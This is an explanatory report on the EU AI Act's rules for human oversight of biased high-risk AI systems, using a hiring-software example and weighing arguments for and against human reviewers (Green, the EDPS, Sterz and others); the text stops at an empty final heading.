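# Human oversight of biased AI systems under the EU AI Act: finding bias, monitoring it and giving redress

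## Biased AI systems and what the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest remaining requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. One of these requirements is human oversight, which means that assigned people must be able to watch a system in use and intervene to reduce harm. That harm may be to health, safety or fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. An AI system endangers that right when it is biased, meaning that its outputs or errors systematically disadvantage a group of people.

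The European Commission warns in its overview *AI Act* that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, which makes it difficult to assess whether someone applying for a job or a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

### How bias enters a hiring system

Suppose a logistics company buys software that scores applicants for jobs as depot manager. The vendor trained it on every CV the company received over ten years and whether the company hired the applicant. Training adjusts the software until its scores match those past outcomes as closely as possible. If managers in those years preferred men to equally good women, the software reproduces that preference along with whatever the managers got right. An accuracy test on the same records will not expose the bias, because the test counts matching a biased decision as correct.

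The company might ask the vendor to delete the applicants' sex from the data. This helps less than one would expect, because other details, such as a career break, years of part-time work or the captaincy of a women's football team, can each reveal an applicant's sex, wholly or in part. Statisticians call such data a proxy. The vendor can remove the football team without losing relevant information. The career break is harder to remove because it also bears on how much recent experience the applicant has.

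The software's outputs can then entrench the pattern. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same spread of qualifications apply, the software might shortlist 100 men and 60 women. An even-handed shortlist of the same length would have included 20 more women. The company will see how the people it hires perform, but not how those 20 women would have performed, so no record will show that the software was wrong about them. When the vendor retrains the software on the new hires, the data will reflect the old preference and seem to support it.

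The AI Act covers these routes in its rules on data. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (unofficial consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Article 15 adds a duty to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. It applies less clearly to a vendor's yearly retraining, but the vendor must still examine the new training data under Article 10.

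### Bias and discrimination

Anyone who has the scores and knows the applicants' sex can find bias by calculating that the software shortlists 10% of the men and 6% of the women. Discrimination is a legal category that does not cover every bias. The AI Act defines neither bias nor discrimination. Where it mentions discrimination, it refers to what Union law already prohibits, chiefly through a set of older equality directives.

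Under those directives, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Neither form requires intent. If the hiring software subtracts points because an applicant is a woman, that is direct discrimination. If it subtracts points for career breaks, which more women than men have, the discrimination is probably indirect, and the company may try to justify the criterion.

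Proxies can make it hard to tell direct from indirect discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. Using a proxy that tracks a protected characteristic perfectly may therefore count as using the characteristic itself, while an employer may be able to justify using a looser proxy. Most patterns that software finds in CVs are probably loose proxies.

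The law does not prohibit every bias. Software that marks down applicants from rural areas is biased against them, but EU equality law does not protect rural residence as such. Protection also varies by field. The directives forbid age discrimination in employment but not in lending, though national law may go further. A measured gap between two groups is a reason to open a legal inquiry, which may end in the company's favour.

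"Bias" can also refer to two problems with the reviewer, the person who sees the system's individual outputs and can accept or override them. The first is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter shows it when she accepts a ranking because the software produced it, without weighing the CV herself. The second is the reviewer's own prejudice. A recruiter who believes that mothers of small children make unreliable managers may push down a woman whom the software had ranked near the top. A vendor can correct the software without fixing either problem. A company that urges its recruiters to trust the software less may reduce automation bias but also make it easier for them to act on their prejudices.

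### Who must do what

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas that include biometrics, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. The European Commission gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as one example. The second is through Annex I, which covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, where the product needs an independent check before sale.

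A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that assessment itself but must document and register it, and an authority can later disagree. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling in EU data protection law includes the automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work, so software that scores job applicants would ordinarily remain high-risk.

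The duties then depend on role:

- The provider, in the example the vendor, develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name; it must manage risks, examine the data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale.
- The deployer, in the example the logistics company, uses the system in its professional work; it must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system's operation, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system endangers people's rights.
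- The affected person, in the example the applicant, has no duties under the Act, but may complain to an authority and may ask the deployer to explain certain decisions.
- The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces these rules; it can inspect a provider's documentation and data sets and order it to correct or withdraw a system.

An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a company builds hiring software for its own use. Under Article 25, a company also becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer might do this by turning an office assistant into a tool for ranking CVs.

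### The postponed timetable

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, EU legislators postponed them through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to a footnote in the signed text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is also dated 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which appears to be a mistake. A press release, the European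 Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), gives the vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) states that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
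| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, for everything without a date of its own |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

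The legislators explained the delay in the recitals, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards and national authorities were both late, and without them companies would have faced higher costs than the original date could justify. Critics have also attacked the changes from industry's side. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. In effect, she objects that the duties remain. That is some comfort to applicants worried about biased software, but they must wait sixteen months longer for the duties to apply.

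She may wait longer than that, because under Article 111(2) the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the deferred date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, a vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of a model before 2 December 2027 may keep selling that model to new customers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Private employers have no such deadline, so an unchanged hiring tool could remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Software that a vendor updates often will probably lose this exemption sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change.

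### What already applies

In the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86, which matter for bias, are outside those sections. They follow the Act's general date and have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear what they can achieve before December 2027.

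Article 4a has the clearest present use. It permits organisations, exceptionally, to process specially protected personal data such as ethnic origin in order to detect and correct bias. The legislators wrote in recital 9 that it should apply from the Act's general date, so that providers could start this work before the high-risk requirements bind them. (Its place in Chapter I, which has applied since 2025, would suggest 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force. Both dates have passed.)

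Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. Both duties cover only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies hiring software as high-risk does not yet apply to it. Under Article 72, providers must also check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply. On this reading, the two duties exist but do not yet have anything to apply to.

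It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The article covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and an applicant could argue that she can claim an explanation today because the list alone identifies the systems. The heading of Annex III weakens this argument because it ties the list to Article 6(2), one of the deferred provisions. Article 111(2) also weakens it, since every hiring system now in use reached the market before the deferred date. The right therefore seems to have no practical effect for her until December 2027, but this is an inference from the wording, and the Act has no express rule for the period before then.

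Under Article 85, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of any provision of the Act, whether or not the system is high-risk. Complaints can therefore cover the rules already in force. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's summary, lists these as the banned practices, the duties for general-purpose models, the transparency rules and AI literacy. A worker whose employer uses software to infer emotions from his face can complain now, because the Act bans that practice outside medical and safety uses. An applicant who suspects that a CV score disadvantages women cannot yet complain of a breach of the high-risk rules. She may also have had no authority to complain to. In July 2026 the law-firm blog Data Protection Report predicted in *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) that most member states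 would miss the August deadline for setting up their authorities. In the meantime, she can still use equality law and data protection law.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves much of its technical content to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, covering quality management, or the internal procedures of organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development that month.

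This gap affects bias directly, because the Act sets no numerical limit on it. Article 10 calls for "appropriate" measures and "sufficiently representative" data. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they choose beforehand. A vendor could treat a shortlisting rate of 10% for men and 6% for women as a failure. It could instead measure only how often the software errs among people the company went on to hire, and find no problem. Providers may comply without a standard, but they must then document how they meet each requirement.

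### Where should the check sit?

Even a careful provider will miss some biases before selling a system, so someone has to catch them once it is in use. In the earlier example of a shortlist of 100 men and 60 women, a recruiter who reads each CV beside its score might notice a strong candidate near the bottom and move her up. An analyst who counts outcomes by sex would see the gap at once but could not tell from the count which women deserved a place. A rejected applicant has the best reason to object but sees only her own rejection, though an authority acting on her complaint could demand the records she lacks. Each of these checks has advocates, and the AI Act makes some provision for all of them, but people disagree about who should be responsible for finding and correcting bias. Some doubt that the recruiter protects anyone and suspect that her presence mostly reassures the company that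 bought the software.

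## The case for a human reviewer who can override the system

A recruiter who reads an application beside its score can correct a biased score before it leads to a rejection, whereas outcome statistics require many past decisions and a complaint comes after the rejection. The recruiter can also ask an applicant about a gap in their CV and later explain the company's decision. Supporters of human review rely mainly on these advantages. Their argument holds even if recruiters rank applicants no better than software does, as long as reviewers correct more of the errors left after the vendor's work than they add.

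### What the provider has to build

The AI Act puts this view into law. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty without changing its wording.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers risks from a system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. A provider must therefore still examine its training data for bias under Article 10, and the reviewer deals with any bias that remains.

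Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the system could hide the score until the recruiter has entered her own rating, and the deployer could have a second recruiter read a sample of the low-scoring applications. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the legislators' explanation of the Act, adds that systems should, where appropriate, help the reviewer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

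A vendor still has these duties when a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

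### Five abilities and one biased score

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the reviewer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Suppose the hiring software subtracts points for career breaks, and a recruiter opens the file of a woman with twelve years in warehousing and a three-year break. She scores 54, and the shortlist requires at least 60.

The recruiter must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. She would need to know that the vendor trained the software on the company's past hiring decisions, so it predicts whom managers used to choose. She would also need to know that it has no information about why someone stopped working. Anomalies are harder to notice, because one woman's low score looks like any other low score. The recruiter will see a pattern only if she reads many files or the screen shows results by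 group.

The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Critics consider this clause weak. In the case of the woman with the career break, it would mean reading about her twelve years of experience before accepting the score of 54 as a fair summary of them.

To interpret the output correctly, the recruiter has to know what 54 means. It may be an estimate that past managers would have hired 54% of similar applicants, which is not the same as a 54% chance that this applicant would do the job well. An explanation might also show that the career break lowered her score by nine points. Without that deduction she would have scored 63 and made the shortlist.

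The recruiter can then disregard, override or reverse the output and shortlist the woman anyway. The Act requires this option "in any particular situation", so a vendor cannot reserve it for obvious malfunctions. But the override helps only this applicant. The next woman with a career break will also lose nine points, and the recruiter will have to catch that case too.

Last, the reviewer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt. For hiring software, a safe halt would presumably mean that the ranking stops and no applicant is automatically rejected while people read the files by hand. A recruiter who has seen the same deduction in a dozen women's scores would have good reason to ask for this.

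### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the system produces more false matches for people of one ethnic origin, the second check gives them another chance to avoid the consequences.

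The second person adds more protection the more independently the two work. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms a false match one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, a false match gets past both about one time in 25. If both have trouble with the same faces, or one sees the other's verdict first, it could get past both nearly one time in five. Recital 73 allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the two checks.

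The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies. The European Commission's *Article 26* also forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. The Act has no two-person rule for hiring, credit or benefits.

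### What the deployer owes the reviewer

An override button is of little use to a recruiter whose manager has told her not to press it. Article 26(2) therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For the recruiter, competence would include knowing what a depot manager does and why a deduction for career breaks may be indirect discrimination. Training would cover this particular software and its known errors. She has authority if her override stands without her manager's approval. Support, the vaguest of the four terms, could include legal advice, technical help and enough time, but the Act mentions none of these. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, so the company decides how many files she handles in a day.

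### Why a person might make decisions fairer

Preventing discrimination is one of several reasons people give for wanting a human reviewer. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) found three claims in the literature that link human oversight to fairness: it corrects bias, makes someone accountable, and brings empathy to decisions so that individual circumstances count.

Air passenger screening is one example of where human review could correct bias. Police use AI to pick out possible criminals from passenger data, but the software produces only probabilities, and officers review its results before deciding whether to investigate anyone further. In its 2022 passenger data judgment, the Court of Justice required member states to give these reviewers "clear and precise rules". Such review reduces bias only if the officers recognise biased results and correct them without adding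 their own prejudices, and experiments on both points have had mixed results.

The accountability argument is that a person should be answerable for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim and cannot be deterred by the threat of liability. This supports having a human reviewer less strongly than it seems to, because the company is a legal person and the applicant can sue it whether or not a recruiter opened her file. Involving a recruiter adds someone who can give reasons for the particular decision, but she may also become a convenient person to blame. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are feelings, not legal findings, but they fit the common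 view that people are responsible only for what they could influence and understand.

The claim about individual circumstances seems the strongest of the three. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and finds out that he has a learning disability or an undiagnosed mental health problem, or looks after his siblings. She can then extend a deadline or change the form of an assessment, where a rigid standard would only have penalised him. Similarly, the recruiter could telephone the applicant and learn that during her break she kept the accounts of her family's haulage firm. The software could use that fact only if it appeared on the CV. But this attention can conflict with equal treatment. If the recruiter telephones only the applicants she likes, others with equally good explanations won't get to give them.

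### Why the Act only partly delivers this

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims, for four reasons. One is that the vendor chooses the oversight measures, even though it is the deployer who knows the setting. A vendor may not know, for example, that the schools near one depot close at noon, so many local mothers have taken a career break. Article 72 lets the vendor collect information from deployers after the sale, but the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate before the system's first use.

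They also object that Article 14 concentrates on technical measures, such as interfaces, and does not explicitly mention organisational ones. That could leave too much to the recruiter, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". In their view, the deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) comes with an obligation to define and test the recruiter's tasks before assigning them. Article 26(3) does not state that obligation, and an employer could contest their reading.

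Their third concern is that explanations can backfire. Engaging with an explanation takes effort, and people tend to treat its mere presence as evidence that the system is competent. A recruiter who reads that the career break lowered a candidate's score by nine points might recognise a proxy for sex, or might assume that the deduction was justified. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Act accounts for the benefits of transparency but not for this side effect.

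Finally, the Act does not require that reviewers have enough time, and it does not specify what should trigger a closer look. A recruiter with only 30 seconds per file could formally have all five abilities but too little time to use them.

Corrêa and colleagues propose that vendors and deployers plan oversight together before first use, and that vendors design interfaces that let the deployer choose when the score appears. They also want deployers to write protocols that specify when reviewers intervene and how long they have, and to train reviewers in psychological effects beyond automation bias. The Act requires none of this, but the Commission's guidelines and the technical standards could still include it.

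### Four conditions for effective oversight

EU data protection authorities faced a similar problem in 2018, when they had to define human involvement in an automated decision. According to Corrêa and colleagues, they required a person with "the authority and competence to change the decision", since anything less would be a token gesture. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require more. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and they call a reviewer effective if and only if she meets all of the following conditions.

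| Condition | What it means | Where the Act provides for it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Override and halt in Article 14(4); authority in Article 26(2) |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | Understanding and interpretation in Article 14(4); competence and training in Article 26(2) |
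| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through | Override, halt and awareness of automation bias in Article 14(4) |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | Little direct equivalent |

The powers a reviewer needs depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications, it may be enough for the reviewer to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

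Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This bears on the accountability claim, because a recruiter who lacks power or knowledge is the wrong person to blame or rely on. Responsibility without fitting intentions is not enough. In their example, a racist who oversees university admissions has all the power and knowledge he needs, but he makes the results worse by overriding the high scores of people of colour.

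They also noticed that Article 14(4) covers the interpretation of a system's output but does not mention its input. Suppose recruitment software misread two overlapping jobs as a career break. The recruiter could find the mistake only if she saw which dates the software had taken from the CV.

Supporters of human oversight can use the four conditions to explain discouraging experiments. The reviewers may have failed because they had too little time, information or power, and might do better with more. This explanation has some merit, but the conditions come from a conceptual argument, and if every failure counts as evidence that one of them was missing, no experiment could count against human oversight. An employer who relies on this explanation should check beforehand that its reviewers meet the conditions, and then measure whether they catch biased scores.

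### A recruiter with a daily quota

Suppose a recruiter at the logistics company must process 120 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her three minutes and 45 seconds for each. Every time she overrides a score, she must write a report that takes 15 minutes.

The reviewer's causal power depends on which files she receives and whether her manager acts on her overrides. In the earlier example, the software shortlisted 160 of 2,000 applicants and left out 20 women whom an even-handed shortlist would have included. If the company gives her only the 160 files, she can remove people but cannot add the missing women, because she never sees the other 1,840. If she sees every file but her manager usually ignores her overrides, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an intervention that only seems to make a difference.

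Suppose instead that she sees every candidate and that her overrides stand. Her epistemic access is still poor. In under four minutes she can read a CV and glance at the explanation, but she cannot call anyone to ask about a career break. If she sees the score first, it also anchors her judgement, and she will tend to notice whatever in the CV fits it. She could avoid this by forming her own opinion before looking at the score, but her quota leaves too little time for that.

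A reviewer's self-control probably declines during the day. By the hundredth file she is tired, and if the software has seemed reliable all week, she is tempted to stop checking. Sterz and colleagues use the psychologists' term "learned carelessness" for people paying less attention because nothing has gone wrong for some time.

The reports may also affect her intentions. One override takes as much time as four files. Ten would take two and a half hours and leave her two and a half minutes for each of the day's 120 applications. According to Sterz and colleagues, having to justify a decision can make reviewers more attentive, but people who must report their overrides may also accept outputs they know are wrong. They also describe a role conflict in hiring. A recruiter whose job is to invite only the best candidates may be able to correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look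 less suitable, partly because of their scores.

The company could fix much of this. It could lower the quota, let her override a score with a short reason, and ask for reports on a random sample of the scores she accepts, so that agreeing is no longer the easier choice. Sterz and colleagues also suggest software that sets aside applications whose evaluation was obviously fair, which would leave her more time for the rest. But the software has to be good at recognising fairness, or it will hide cases she should see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but argues that motivating and satisfying work could still make suitable intentions more likely.

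### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), developed a practical guideline on Article 14 with participants in a Spanish pilot scheme for the AI Act, and last revised it on 10 December 2025. The guideline is not binding and is meant to help companies until harmonised standards are ready. AESIA refers them to a draft European standard that then covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July 2026, human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists as under development. The German edition of that draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October.

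AESIA assigns most of the technical work to the provider, which should supply a monitoring interface, a way to stop the system and guidance on governing it. The deployer should adapt that guidance to its own organisation. It needs a team that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. It also needs supervision procedures, regular risk assessments, and training followed by a test.

The deployer also decides how much autonomy the system has. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the result afterwards. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions, because damage to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. In one of its examples, software proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official examines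 each application and sets the final amount based on the family's economic and social situation. AESIA acknowledges that the volume of decisions often makes it impossible for a person to intervene in every action. An agency that followed the recommendation without hiring enough officials would put them in the same position as the recruiter with the quota.

The officials should also receive plain-language information about the system's overall performance, including its accuracy and how consistently it treats families with similar characteristics. This could reveal some biases that no individual score would. AESIA also recommends that the system record both its own proposal and the person's final decision. For the logistics company, these records would show how often recruiters depart from the score and in which direction.

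AESIA's most distinctive proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice them. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for training and for tests before the system goes live. It must never run on real cases, where a planted error could harm someone. In AESIA's example, the software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs, which an attentive official can tell from the file. Bias in a hiring score is rarely so obvious. To test whether recruiters notice it, the company could give them two nearly identical CVs on different days, one with a career break and a score nine points lower, and see who questions the difference.

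## The case that human review gives false assurance

Suppose the logistics company runs that test and hardly any recruiter questions the nine-point difference. Supporters of human review would advise giving recruiters more time and better training. Sceptics are more concerned that recruiters' presence reassures managers, courts and applicants even if the recruiters cannot catch bias. They argue that a company that believes it has a working check has less reason to repair the software or stop using it, so people can be worse protected with a reviewer than without one.

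### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ben Green. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine takes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does. Others let officials use an algorithm's advice as long as they remain free to depart from it. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, for instance by someone who understands the system and has authority to overrule it. Article 14 of the AI Act, then still a proposal, fits best in this third group.

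Green concluded from the experiments available to him that people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. Of these policies, a restriction on fully automated decisions is the easiest to satisfy, because an agency can have an official click through a list of outputs without any benefit to the people on the list.

Policies that rely on discretion depend on officials being able to tell when an algorithm's advice is wrong. In the studies Green reviewed, people often followed poor advice and overrode good advice. A score can also change an official's priorities. A judge who sees an estimated risk of reoffending may start to give that risk more weight relative to the other aims of sentencing, without deciding to.

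Legislators who want "meaningful" involvement usually add explanations and training. Green found little evidence that these make people better at spotting mistakes, and some evidence that explanations increase trust whether or not the advice is right.

### How review lends legitimacy and moves the blame

Green's second objection, which follows from the first, is that promising a check people cannot perform makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should have rejected. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, commercial software that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. The court required a written warning about doubts over how the software classified minority offenders, and trusted judges to use their discretion. But a judge who has read the warning still does not know whether a particular offender's score is too high,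 or by how much.

Austria's public employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, using a model that gave women lower scores. It told critics that caseworkers would make the final decision. But caseworkers would have had to correct, case by case, a deduction that the designers had built into the model for all women.

When something goes wrong, the person who made the final decision is also the easiest to blame. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done too little to check the match, but Green argues that blaming them lets the vendor and the department that bought the software avoid responsibility.

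These cases show officials using human review to defend a system, but not that they would have given the system up without that defence. Without it, the Wisconsin court might have banned COMPAS from sentencing, or it might have allowed its use without any warning. Green's claim that oversight policies help bad systems survive is plausible, but nobody has been able to compare what happens to such systems with and without those policies.

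### What the EU's data protection watchdog thinks people get wrong

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of this scepticism. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that it considers flawed. Two concern the technology, including the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Hiring software, for example, may instead score an unfamiliar foreign qualification as confidently as any other. Seven concern how people and systems work together, such as the assumptions that explanations improve oversight and that a reviewer can make up for a defective system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

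One of the twelve is that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. The EDPS illustrates it with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in north-east England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the tool. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one 2019 news report that the scores "guided decisions", which is what the police had bought the tool to do. Without knowing how often officers departed from the scores, and whether they were right to, we cannot tell whether they were deferring to the tool or agreeing with it.

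A better example for the sceptics comes from Poland, where employment offices used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to place jobseekers in one of three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. They had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Defenders of human review can also use this case, since managers could have removed each of these obstacles without changing the algorithm.

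The EDPS advises deployers whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as fully automated. The EDPS also favours rejecting some systems outright, such as those that infer emotions in recruitment, because human review cannot fix a method that does not work.

### A duty to make reviewers aware

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will do much, partly because the duty falls on providers, who are either the wrong party or not the only one that should bear it.

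| Factor that affects automation bias | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of the output | Provider |
| Instructions and warnings | Provider |
| Workload and time pressure | Deployer |
| Training and selection of reviewers | Deployer |
| Who answers for mistakes | Deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Reviewer, and the deployer through shifts and hiring |

The vendor of the hiring software could claim to have met its obligation by putting a notice about automation bias on the login screen, which the recruiter would read on her first morning before starting on her 120 files. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 calls for measures that actually reduce over-reliance. They also think Article 26(2), which requires competent and trained reviewers, can plausibly be read as giving deployers a matching duty for the factors they control. That reading would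 close much of the gap, but an employer could dispute it because Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

Proof is harder still because awareness is a state of mind. An authority would probably have to show that over-reliance occurred and infer that the measures against it had failed. A single decision will seldom show over-reliance. If the recruiter accepted the score of 54, she may have ignored the CV, or she may have read it and agreed. A high rate of agreement across many decisions is not proof by itself either. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, the Spanish police system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could reach that rate by carefully checking the recommendations of a good system or by accepting those of a bad one without scrutiny.

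An authority could re-enact the review as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much. They consider expert testimony the most realistic route. A psychologist could examine the interface, the training and the time stamps in the log. If the recruiter accepted 200 scores in a row at ten seconds each, it would be hard to argue that she had weighed the CVs. Such evidence depends on records held by the provider and the deployer, not by the applicant.

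Often there is also no agreed correct outcome to judge the reviewer against. In one hiring example, a provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's 40%, so the ratio is 75% and the system has missed the provider's target. The deployer may still consider the selection fair. EU equality law sets no fixed ratio that would settle the question, since courts look at context. And with groups this small, inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. Whether a recruiter who accepted the result relied too much on the software therefore depends on whose standard of fairness one applies.

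A vendor that fears a fine could design its system to make reviewers distrust it. Recruiters might then follow a hunch and reject applicants whom the software had rightly ranked high. The Act has a clause about people who trust software too much, but none about people who trust it too little.

Automation bias can also affect systems outside Article 14. One exception in Article 6(3) may exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if it only detects departures from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Software that flags a teacher's marks as unusually generous might qualify. The teacher may then lower the marks because they were flagged. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exception sets no standard for proper review.

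### Justifying the system first

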